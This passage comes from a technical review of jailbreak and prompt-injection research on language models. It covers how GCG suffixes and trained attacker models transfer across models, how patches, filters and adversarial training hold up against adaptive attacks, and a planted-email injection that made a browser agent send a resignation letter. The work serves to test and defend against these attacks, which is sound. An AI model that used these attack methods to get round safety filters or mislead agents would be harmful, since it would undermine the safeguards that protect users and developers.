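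Transfer also depended on when the search stopped. In the run on four source models, the loss fell steeply over the first half and then levelled off. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half but began to fall in the second. The search probably overfitted, with early swaps exploiting weaknesses that many models share and later ones exploiting peculiarities of the source models. The suffix with the lowest loss may therefore not transfer best, and the researchers might have achieved higher success rates by stopping earlier.

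### Evidence against reliable transfer

In April 2024, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy) tested how well suffixes transferred among 13 open models and found the results inconsistent. Models trained by preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies, were extremely hard to jailbreak even when the search ran directly on them. Models that had learned refusal from example replies were much less robust. However, Zou and colleagues had found a suffix that worked on 84% of new requests to Llama 2, which Meta had trained on such comparisons. Some of the direct searches may therefore have failed because they were weak.

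Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used GCG to make 100 suffixes, each for a different request, and picked one that worked across many requests to Qwen 1.8B. They had wanted to study more suffixes and models, but they also found it difficult to get suffixes that were both universal and transferable.

GCG suffixes have mostly transferred poorly to newer commercial models. Xu and colleagues optimised a suffix on Vicuna 7B with their improved version of GCG. It succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on few requests to GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Gemini 2 Flash. The 82% may be somewhat high, because the test included the 25 requests they used in the search. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GCG inputs from Qwen3 8B succeeded 2.0% of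 the time on o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Xiao and colleagues report much more transfer. Suffixes that plain GCG found on Llama 2 succeeded on an average of 52.5% of requests to seven other models, and their broader search raised this to 69.7%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the two rates were 44.8% and 56.7%. But their main comparison doesn't include the success rate without a suffix, and the results suggest that Gemini may have answered many of the requests anyway. Three versions of GCG succeeded on 30%, 44% and 64% of requests to Llama 2, but on 43%, 45% and 42% of the same requests to Gemini. If the suffixes caused most of the successes on Gemini, its rates would probably differ more. The broader search did raise all three rates, so the suffixes probably had some effect.

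### Why some inputs transfer

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which can all be true at once.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| One model learned from the other's outputs | Training a source model on the target's replies increases transfer |
| The models represent text in similar ways | Similar models share more failures, even if one did not learn from the other |
| The search overfits to its source model | Transfer falls if the search runs too long and rises with more varied source models |

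Zou and colleagues suggested the first explanation because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which might make it a good stand-in for GPT-3.5. Their single-suffix results support this only weakly. Compared with using no suffix, the better Vicuna suffix raised the success rate by 32.5 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and 26.5 on GPT-4. The gap between the two models was much larger for the ensemble, in good part because GPT-4 often responded to the joined suffix by asking for clarification.

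Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the prediction by training Qwen 2.5 7B on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They repeated this with two other pairs of models. The training data also included the trained model's own refusals of harmful requests, so that it would keep refusing them. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked well on the trained model were then more likely to work on the model it had learned from. GCG suffixes transferred better too. The training data contained none of the other model's replies to harmful requests, so the improvement did not come from copying examples of its failures. As a control, training on a third model's replies would show whether any extra training has the same effect.

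The same researchers also tested the second explanation. They recorded each model's internal activity for 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt. They defined the similarity of two models as the number of neighbour links the models share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if model A places "plum" nearest to "grape" and "cherry", and model B places it nearest to "cherry" and "lavender", they share one of three links, so their similarity is 0.33.

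Angell and colleagues then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, with ten replies to each. They measured how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was never poor for highly similar models, but it was also good for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity is not necessary for transfer. The first two explanations overlap, because training one model on another's replies made the two more similar, raising similarity from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair.

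This measure of similarity is the same in both directions, but how well suffixes transfer between two models often depends on the direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes on each of four small models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B, which was harder to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 3B than suffixes from Qwen did to Llama.

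To find out which suffixes travel well, they used a model's *refusal direction*, which Arditi and colleagues had identified. This is the model's average internal activity on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. Ball and colleagues measured how far a suffix pushes the activity back along this direction:

push = a_before · v − a_after · v

where v is the refusal direction and a is the activity before or after adding the suffix. If the first product is 3.0 and the second is 0.5, the push is 2.5.

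A larger push made a suffix more likely to work on other requests to the same model. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 and 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original mattered much less, multiplying the odds by at most 1.9 per standard deviation. Push also predicted success when suffixes moved from Llama to Qwen, but too few suffixes worked in the other direction to test this. Push may explain the asymmetry, since a push strong enough for a resistant model could be more than enough for a weaker one. However, when Ball and colleagues rewarded push during the search on Llama, the best setting raised the average success rate across requests only from 1.4% to 2.1%.

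Transfer fell late in Zou and colleagues' 2023 search, and RAILS improved with more varied source models. Both results fit the overfitting explanation. But adding source models doesn't improve transfer to every target model. Adding Guanaco to the 2023 search raised the single-suffix success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%.

Attacker LLMs can overfit too. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained attackers to hold multi-turn conversations. Those trained on a single target model averaged about 70% on unfamiliar model families, while one trained on both gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B reached 89.6% on the unfamiliar Qwen family. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of training on a second target, because the single-target averages appear to include harder models than Qwen.

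### Readable prompts and learned attackers

Readable prompts have transferred to recent models better than random-looking suffixes. The *Attention-Guided Reward* paper tested whether prompts that had succeeded on Qwen3 8B also worked on two commercial models. Its method, AGR, trains an attacker LLM by reinforcement learning.

| Method | Type of input | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
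| GCG | Random-looking suffix | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| AutoDAN | Readable, from a genetic search | 16.0% | 14.7% |
| PAIR | Readable, from an untrained attacker LLM | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| AGR | Readable, from a trained attacker LLM | 64.0% | 71.3% |

A readable prompt may transfer better because it works through its meaning, which different models interpret similarly, while a random-looking suffix may depend on how one model processes particular tokens. But readability can't explain the difference between PAIR and AGR, since both write prompts in ordinary language.

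A trained attacker can also write new prompts for each model. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker to write prompt injections. When trained directly against GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra, the attacker had no successes to learn from, so the researchers trained it first against GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. The final attacker succeeded within ten attempts on 45.0% of test cases against Terra. Without further training, it also worked on six other models, including GPT-6 Luna (47.3%) and Muse Spark 1.2 (35.5%).

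Using GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano as the first model cut the success rate on GPT-5.6 Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%. An attacker can learn to beat a weak model without learning much that helps against a strong one.

Zymet and colleagues tested whether their bandit, which chooses instructions for an attacker LLM, could move between models without retraining.

| Trained on, then tested on | Exploration | Random choice | Transferred bandit | Bandit trained on the tested model |
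|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B | More | 8.8% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B | Less | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B | More | 25.2% | 31.2% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B | Less | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

The transferred bandit beat random choice every time. With less exploration, transferring it from the harder model to the easier one barely reduced the success rate, while transferring it the other way cut the rate nearly in half. The figures in the last column are somewhat lower than direct training can achieve, because they include attempts from before the bandit had learned anything.

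Learned attackers still fail to transfer to some models. *TrailBlazer* (2026) reports that an attacker trained on a Llama model succeeded 94.9% of the time on Qwen3 14B but did poorly on gpt-oss-20b. *MAGIC* (2026), which is unrelated to the GCG variant of the same name, trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The attacker did better than an untrained one on every ordinary model tested, but it lost most of that advantage against the defender it had trained with.

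### How to run a transfer test

A tester can avoid most of these problems by deciding in advance which models and requests the search may use:

1. **Hold out models.** Search on one group of models, choose the final inputs and the stopping point on a second, and report results on a third. Choosing on the models in the final test would make the results look too good. At least one test model should come from a family that the search never used.
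2. **Hold out goals.** Use requests that differ in subject from those in the search, and report old and new ones separately.
3. **Run a no-attack baseline.** Send the plain requests to each test model with the same system prompt, sampling settings and judge.
4. **Match the number of attempts.** If the attack gets three tries per request, give the plain request three tries as well.
5. **Report each input's success rate.** Show the average and the range across inputs beside the success rates of the best input and the ensemble.

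The table gives invented results for 100 new requests to a toy model that should never write "purple".

| Input | One reply | Any of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 20% | 45% |
| Suffix A | 30% | |
| Suffix B | 35% | |
| Suffix C | 25% | |
| Suffixes A, B and C, one reply each | | 60% |

When plain requests get as many attempts as the ensemble, the attack adds 15 percentage points. Comparing the ensemble's 60% with the 20% for one plain request would overstate the gain as 40 points, because the ensemble gets more attempts. The average suffix adds 10 points to a single attempt.

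Yin and colleagues' results show why the separate figures matter. Against GPT-5.6 Terra, a single injection succeeded 18.3% of the time, while at least one of ten succeeded on 45.0% of test cases. If each attempt had an independent 18.3% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed on about 87% of cases, so the successes were concentrated on certain cases. The attacker had trained only on GitHub tasks, and its ten-attempt success rate was 58.3% on GitHub tasks, 45.0% on daily-life tasks and 31.7% on shopping tasks.

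A tester also needs several independently found inputs, because a tester learns little about how the next suffix will perform by trying one suffix on hundreds of requests. Zou and colleagues used 388 requests but only three suffixes from separate searches. In one of Xiao and colleagues' experiments, three runs of the same method had an average success rate of 40.8% on Qwen2 7B, with a standard deviation of 30.9 points, so the average alone would have hidden how much the runs differed.

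When the inputs don't transfer, the tester should search on the target model itself if they have access to it. Even when some inputs transfer, the test can miss many of the target's failures. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 35.5% of test cases when they first tried it on Muse Spark 1.2, and on 82.3% after further training against that model.

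## Patching the failures that were found

*Patching* means changing a model, or a filter around it, so that the inputs a search has found no longer cause failures. It is easy to block those exact inputs but much harder to block the ones that the next search will find.

### Kinds of patch

The simplest patch is a blocklist, which rejects any message that contains a string on the list. The developer can widen it with *regular expressions*, patterns that each match many strings. Suppose a search finds that "What do red and blue paint make?" gets a toy model to write the forbidden word "purple". The developer could block that sentence, or any message that contains both "red" and "blue". The wider rule catches more rewordings, but it also blocks harmless questions such as "Does red or blue paint dry faster?"

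The developer can also train a filter. The developer labels the found inputs as attacks and a sample of ordinary messages as harmless, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. The filter runs alongside the model and doesn't change its weights, so the developer can update the filter quickly.

The developer can also fine-tune the model itself on the inputs the search found, each paired with a refusal. The training data should include ordinary requests with helpful answers too, or the model may learn to refuse everything. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists other interventions: rewriting the user's message before the model reads it, adjusting the model's computation as it runs, or revising the reply.

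### Minimising loss on a fixed set

These patches share an objective. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the found inputs, and let θ be whatever the developer can change, such as the blocklist, the filter's weights or the model's weights. The developer looks for the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ) + λB(θ)

Here ℓ(θ, xᵢ) is high if the patched system still fails on input xᵢ, B(θ) measures the damage to ordinary requests, and λ sets how much that damage counts. For a blocklist, ℓ is 1 if the input gets through and 0 if it doesn't.

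An attack search holds the model fixed and looks for inputs with a low target-string loss. Patching holds the inputs fixed and changes the system until they stop working. No other failure-inducing input appears in the formula, so a system can score perfectly by memorising the list. (Adversarial training differs because it generates new attacks as the model changes.)

Memorising the list achieves almost nothing when the set of possible inputs is vast. There are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. If one in 10¹⁰ makes the toy model write "purple", about 10⁸⁴ sequences cause a failure. Blocking 10,000 of them removes one part in 10⁸⁰, which is too little for any test to measure. A program that samples sequences at random would still need about 10¹⁰ attempts per success. The blocklist would barely slow a better search either, since changing one token of a blocked sequence may be enough to get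 past it.

A patch therefore helps only if it *generalises*, meaning that it also stops failures that weren't on the list. The relevant quantity is the share of the search's proposals that cause a failure. If that share is p and the proposals are independent, the search needs 1/p proposals on average to find one. Suppose p is 1% and each patch generalises well enough to cut it by 10%. After 22 patches, the share is

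1% × 0.9²² ≈ 0.098%

and the average search takes about 1,000 proposals instead of 100. That could stop someone who pays for each reply or risks losing an account, but not someone who can run thousands of attempts overnight.

The calculation assumes that the attacker keeps drawing proposals from the same distribution. If all 22 patches dealt with questions about mixing paint, they may have had no effect on questions about fruit. An attacker who switches to fruit, where 1% of proposals still cause a failure, again needs only 100 attempts. An attacker LLM that reads the refusals can make this switch without anyone telling it to.

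### When finding and fixing is enough

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, proved conditions under which repeated testing and repair will eventually remove every failure. There must be a finite number N of possible attacks. In each round, testing must have at least some fixed chance ε of finding any given attack that still works. Every attack found must lead to a repair that works, and later updates must not undo it. The probability that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most

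N(1 − ε)ᵗ

This falls to zero as t grows, but the decline can be very slow. If each round finds one attack, ε is at most 1/N at the start, so with 10⁸⁴ failing sequences the guarantee has no practical value.

Patching can take far fewer rounds when each repair stops a whole family of attacks. Majumdar and Chavan consider a tester who draws one attack at random each round, including some that already have a repair. With 1,000 attacks and repairs that each stop only one, the formula in their paper gives an average of about 7,485 rounds to stop them all. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair stops a whole family, the average is 29 rounds.

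Real systems also keep changing. Longer context windows and new tools make new attacks possible, and Majumdar and Chavan show that this weakens the guarantee. Each attack still gets a repair eventually, but there may never be a time when all of them have one. Fine-tuning for another purpose can also weaken an earlier repair, which breaks the last condition.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

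Experiments can test whether real patches generalise, but the result depends on how hard the tester tries to get round them. An *adaptive attack* is a search redesigned for the defence it is testing. The tester may change how the search proposes inputs, how it scores them or which ones it allows. For example, if a toy system has a filter that gives each message an alarm score, the tester can add that score to the target-string loss. The search then looks for inputs that make "purple" likely without setting off the filter, whereas a generic search would waste many attempts on inputs that the filter rejects.

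Nasr and colleagues carried out the best-known test of this kind in October 2025. They chose 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. For each one, they picked the attacks they thought most likely to work from four types:

- **Gradient search:** GCG, which they used on one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacker LLM made five attempts per session, reading the replies and scores as it went, with 32 sessions for each test case. The program then updated its weights.
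- **Evolutionary search:** a language model rewrote promising inputs, another graded the results from 1 to 10, and an archive kept the candidates varied. Each search could use up to 800 queries.
- **People:** more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

They allowed a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

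| Kind of defence | Number tested | Result of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | At least 95% success on each |
| Fine-tuning on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% success |
| Separate filters | 4 | Above 90% on three, 71% on the other |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% on one; the other failed in every case |

The table shows that the low success rates in the original papers came largely from weak attacks. It can't be used to rank the kinds of defence, because the tests used different tasks and models.

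The fine-tuned models are the closest to an ordinary patch. One of them, MetaSecAlign 70B, is Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to resist prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues tested both models in the AgentDojo simulation.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Success of a fixed attack | 35% | 5% |
| Success of the evolutionary search | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries to the first success | 14 | 37 |
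| Ordinary tasks completed | 57% | 73% |

Fine-tuning cut the fixed attack's successes by six-sevenths. The search still found nearly as many failures as before, but it needed about two and a half times as many queries to find them. A fixed attack can also understate the vulnerability of a model with no added defence. The same fixed attack never worked on an undefended GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded 75% of the time.

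Some defences reduced the search's success. The most resistant filter lowered the success rate from 100% to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 75% to 49% on GPT-5 Mini. But the filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per scenario and expect that several runs in parallel would succeed more often.

People still found failures that the search missed. The automated search and the human participants both attempted 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while the participants together succeeded on all of them. This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as a success for them if any participant succeeded, and up to several hundred tried each one. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two.

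Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures of fine-tuned defences to training on a fixed set of attacks. Such sets are small, so a model can overfit to them, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within them. Researchers had already seen this problem with image classifiers. A later case is JBShield, a defence that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity and steers the model back towards safe behaviour. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that a version of GCG redesigned for this defence still succeeded on up to 30.7% of HarmBench requests.

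### Patches that generalise

Learning from found failures may still help. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) accepted that new jailbreaks would keep appearing and asked how much a developer could learn from a single example of each.

They used six jailbreak strategies, including PAIR, ReNeLLM and requests written in code. For each one, they gave a language model a successful jailbreak and had it write up to 1,000 variants in the same style with different harmful goals, a step they call *proliferation*. They then used the examples and variants in five kinds of patch: regular expressions, a fine-tuned filter, a simple classifier based on text embeddings, a filter that sees similar past attacks in its prompt, and an extra instruction added to the user's message.

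Each patch was tested on new jailbreaks made with the same six strategies and on altered versions of those strategies. For instance, a patch for requests in one cipher had to stop requests in another. The fine-tuned filter did best, cutting the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original strategies and 93.6% on the altered ones, averaged over three target models. Regular expressions also worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of their benefit than the filter did on the altered ones.

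The variants account for much of the improvement. When the researchers trained the filter on only the original six or so examples, repeated many times, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both kinds of test. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. In the objective above, the variants replace a handful of points with a sample from the region around each one, which makes memorising them less useful.

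The filter refused only slightly more ordinary requests than before. But its training data and the test of false refusals both used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so the increase could be larger for other users.

Peng and colleagues prepared the test attacks in advance, which is the main reason for caution. PAIR normally rewrites its prompts in response to refusals, but here it could not adapt to the patched filter. The results are good evidence that one example can protect against closely related attacks, but they only weakly indicate how well the patch would withstand an attacker who studies it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might find ways around it.

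Developers can also build defenses without first finding attacks. Anthropic trained filters on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not help with. These filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. To limit false refusals, Anthropic also added harmless queries written by a contractor. It warned that the filters may not stop every universal jailbreak.

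### Raising the cost of an attack

Even an imperfect patch can make attacks unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race to find a weakness. Let m be the rate at which the developer finds and fixes weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and μ the rate at which it repairs those that someone has exploited. An attacker who cares only about profit gives up if

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where v is the value of a working attack per day, r is the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort, and c is the cost of that effort. Suppose an attack earns $100 a day, and $20 buys enough effort to find one every ten days on average. The right-hand side is 100 × 0.1 / 20 = 0.5. A developer who takes four days on average to find a weakness first (m = 0.25) would then need to repair exploited ones within half a day on average (μ = 2). Doubling the speed of repair halves the rate of discovery needed.

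In December 2025, OpenAI strengthened the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas after its automated red teaming uncovered a new class of prompt injections. The company said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025), but that it could find new attacks earlier and keep making them harder to carry out.

Peng and colleagues point out that this approach works best when each failure does little damage, because the developer then has time to notice and respond. If a single reply could cause a catastrophe, a patch the next day is too late. The profit calculation also offers little protection against someone willing to pay any price to cause harm.

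### Later tests of learned repairs

By 2026, researchers were testing repairs against attackers that could respond to them. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a model's weights fixed and builds a library of written safety rules. After each task, a judge reads what the model did. If the judge finds harm, a language model writes a rule about what to check and how to respond, and files it under a more general rule if one exists. For each new task, the defense adds the most relevant rules to the defended model's instructions.

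*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests two fine-tuning methods, activation consistency training (ACT) and the related BCT. It trains an attacker LLM from scratch against each combination of model and defence. The table shows the success rates from both papers. AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming use language models to lead their attacks, and X-Teaming spreads each attack over several turns.

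| Repair | Target model | Attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policies | DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98% | 18% |
| Learned policies | DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50% | 8% |
| Learned policies | Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19% | 10% |
| Learned policies | Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28% | 11% |
| ACT | Qwen3 8B | Trained attacker | 100% | 0% |
| BCT | Qwen3 8B | Trained attacker | 100% | 30% |
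| ACT | gpt-oss-20b | Trained attacker | 94% | 1% |
| BCT | gpt-oss-20b | Trained attacker | 94% | 1% |

These results are much better than those of the 2025 defences, and weak attacks can't explain them, since most of the attacks did well on the unrepaired models. Existing filters helped far less in the same tests. With Llama Guard 3 in front of DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded 98% of the time.

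But neither paper settles the question. The two attackers that Le and colleagues tested rewrote their prompts in response to the defended model's replies, but both were general-purpose searches, not redesigned to exploit a library of policies. The defence also learned from attacks of the same kind throughout the test.

The ACT result, a 0% success rate for an attacker trained from scratch, could mean that the repair is strong or that the attacker never learned to attack. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning may learn nothing if it never succeeds, as Yin and colleagues found when they trained one directly against GPT-5.6 Terra. Training the attacker on the unrepaired model first would help distinguish the two explanations.

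A repair can also leak information. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested filters that block an AI agent's actions and explain why, which helps the agent find a permitted way to finish its task. In these tests, the attacker could also read the explanations. With handwritten rules for what to explain, attacks succeeded 39.3% of the time, compared with 30.3% when the filter gave no reason. Explanations learned from earlier attacks lowered the rate to 31.1%, and the agent completed 9.8 percentage points more of its ordinary tasks under attack than with the silent filter. So a tester should let the search read every message a real attacker would see.

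### Checking a patch

Before patching, the developer should set aside some of the failures, ideally whole families of them, to test whether the patch generalises. After patching, the tester reruns every old failure, including those from earlier patches, in case the new patch has undone an earlier one. The tester then reruns the original search from scratch. If it takes more queries than before, the patch has made that particular attack harder.

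The tester then redesigns the search and runs it again. The tester gives the search access to the patched system, tells the attacker LLM or human testers how the patch works, and adjusts the score and starting prompts to account for the patch. Varying the settings of the original attack also helps. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the version of PAIR with the highest success rate failed on some requests where other versions succeeded, so a developer who patches only the failures that version finds may leave the others in place.

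Finally, the tester measures false refusals. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) tests for these with harmless requests that closely resemble the failure. It contains 400 confirmed jailbreaks from eight open models. For each jailbreak, it adds 19 generated variants with the same harmful aim, five generated harmless requests with the same structure, and five that are also harmless but reuse the harmful words. For the toy model, "Which colour is a plum?" would be a variant of "What colour is a plum?", "What colour is a banana?" would share its structure, and "Where do plums grow?" would share its key word.

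The researchers tested four patches that steer a model's internal activity towards refusal. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, including the percentage-point change in its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

| Patch | Harmful requests refused | Similar harmless requests refused | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 2.9% | |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 26.2% | −2.5 |
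| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 34.7% | −5.8 |
| AST | 88.4% | 52.2% | −6.2 |
| CAST | 81.5% | 29.2% | −0.1 |

CAST barely changed the model's MMLU score, but it made the model refuse ten times as many of the harmless requests that most resemble the patched failure. By contrast, AlphaSteer left 95.8% of the similar harmless requests unrefused on Mistral 7B but lowered the MMLU score by 10.3 points. Testers therefore need to check both MMLU and refusals of similar harmless requests. The harmful variants are mostly rewordings, so testers still need to run a new search even if the patched model scores well on them.

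The table below gives invented results for a patch to the "purple" model.

| Test | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs used for the patch | 100% fail | 0% fail |
| Rewordings of those inputs | 60% fail | 5% fail |
| Original search, run again | 80% success, median 50 queries | 70% success, median 200 queries |
| Redesigned search | 82% success, median 45 queries | 78% success, median 60 queries |
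| Harmless questions about colours | 2% refused | 20% refused |
| Ordinary requests | 0.5% refused | 0.6% refused |

The original search now takes four times as many queries, so the patch would slow down someone who keeps using the old attack. But the redesigned search still succeeds almost as often as before, with few extra queries. The first two rows alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the developer had nearly solved the problem. The model also refuses ten times as many harmless questions about colours. Even the small rise in refusals of ordinary requests may matter, because attacks are rare. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, an increase of 0.1 percentage points means about ten more refusals of ordinary requests for every attack.

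## Training against a search that keeps running

A patch fixes failures that a search has already found, while adversarial training repeats the search as the model changes, so the training data keeps including attacks that work on a model close to the current one. Researchers developed the method on small image classifiers, and OpenAI now uses it on its largest language models.

### The min-max objective

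Let θ be the model's weights and A(g) the set of inputs that an attacker with goal g may send. The loss ℓ, the damage B and its weight λ are the same as in the patching objective. The developer looks for the θ that minimises

E_g [ max ℓ(θ, x) over x in A(g) ] + λB(θ)

where E_g is the average over goals. The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum is the training. Unlike the fixed list used in patching, the worst input depends on θ, so a change that stops one attack may simply make another the worst.

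The table shows invented probabilities that a toy model writes the forbidden word "purple".

| Version of the model | Paint question | Plum question | Lavender question | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the stored failures contain only the paint question, patching prefers version A. The min-max objective prefers version B.

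The objective assumes that someone can find the worst input. Searches over text can get stuck, so the program trains on x̂, the worst input it managed to find, and

ℓ(θ, x̂) ≤ max ℓ(θ, x)

Suppose the search only tries prompts about paint and lavender. It would estimate version A's worst case as 0.5 instead of 0.7, and further training would remove the plum failure only by luck. A low loss at the end of training can therefore mean that the model is robust, or only that it has become hard for this particular search to break.

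### One training cycle with GCG

The team behind HarmBench built an early version for language models, R2D2 (2024), with GCG as the inner search. A full GCG run before every weight update would take far too long. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of harmful requests, each with its own suffix, and improves the suffixes a little at a time. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Draw a few requests and their current suffixes from the pool.
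2. Run a few steps of GCG on each suffix, using gradients from the current weights.
3. Update the weights to make the affirmative target string less likely after each suffix and a refusal more likely.
4. In the same update, train on ordinary conversations so that the model stays helpful.
5. Return the suffixes to the pool, and occasionally replace some with new ones to keep the pool varied.

In a toy run, GCG might raise the probability of "Sure, purple" from 1% to 30%. The weight update then cuts it to 5%, and in the next cycle GCG finds a swap that raises it to 20%. If GCG raises the probability by less each cycle, the model is becoming harder for GCG to attack.

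R2D2 made a model with 7 billion parameters much more resistant to GCG than Llama 2 was, but slightly worse at ordinary conversation. It gave much less protection against PAIR and TAP, whose readable prompts are very different from GCG's suffixes. Andriushchenko and colleagues later reached a 100% success rate on the same model by combining random search with a handwritten prompt suited to that model.

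### Perturbing activations instead of tokens

*Latent adversarial training* avoids the search over tokens. The program runs the model on a harmful request and adds a small list of numbers, δ, to its *activations*, the numbers that the model computes between its layers. The inner problem becomes

max ℓ(θ, h + δ), with the length of δ at most ε

where h stands for the original activations. Because δ can change smoothly, the program can follow the gradient as it would with an image. Each cycle first adjusts δ to make a harmful reply more likely, then updates the weights so that the model refuses despite δ. The program also trains on ordinary requests, and discards δ once training is over.

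This saves a lot of compute. For a target with 7 billion parameters and an input of 100 tokens, as in the earlier example, the forward and backward pass needed for one weight update takes about 4.2 × 10¹² FLOPs.

| Inner search for one training example | FLOPs | Relative to the weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Full GCG run of 500 steps | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 86,000 times |
| Five GCG steps from a stored suffix | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 860 times |
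| Sixteen gradient steps on the activations | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 16 times |

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reported better protection against jailbreaks than R2D2 with orders of magnitude less computation.

The weakness is that δ does not correspond to any particular text. Some perturbations within the limit are ones that no input could cause, so the model is partly trained to resist attacks that can't happen. Some real inputs push the activations further than ε, or in ways that the training didn't cover. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested several defences, including one trained on perturbed activations. Automated single-message attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time, but people attacking over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests.

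### From a browser agent to GPT-Red

An attacker LLM can also serve as the inner search, and it can aim at multi-step failures that are hard to express as a target string. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the company's browser agent. Before submitting an injection, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator, read a full record of the agent's simulated reasoning and actions, and revise the draft. This gave it an advantage over outside attackers, who never see the agent's reasoning.

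In one attack, the program planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained the agent on attacks like this, focusing on those that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. The company didn't publish attack success rates from before and after the training, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it had helped.

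OpenAI kept training stronger attackers and used them on each new model. In July 2026 it described the strongest so far, GPT-Red, in a paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026) and a shorter announcement (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026). GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and training it took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model.

GPT-Red learned by *self-play*, in which an attacker and a group of defender models train at the same time. Each cycle goes as follows:

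1. The program draws a task, a defender and a place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to delete a folder.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It can write code to test many variations at once.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Automated checks reject it if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something that a real outsider couldn't change.
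4. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
5. The program rewards both models according to what happened and updates their weights.

The attacker earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. For prompt injections, the defender has to ignore the attack and finish the user's task. The table shows invented rewards for the earlier example of a recipe page with a planted "banana" instruction.

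| What happens | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The defender writes "banana" | 1 | 0 |
| The defender summarises the recipe | 0 | 1 |
| The defender refuses to read the page | 0 | 0 |
| The attacker breaks the rules | 0 | No attack to resist |

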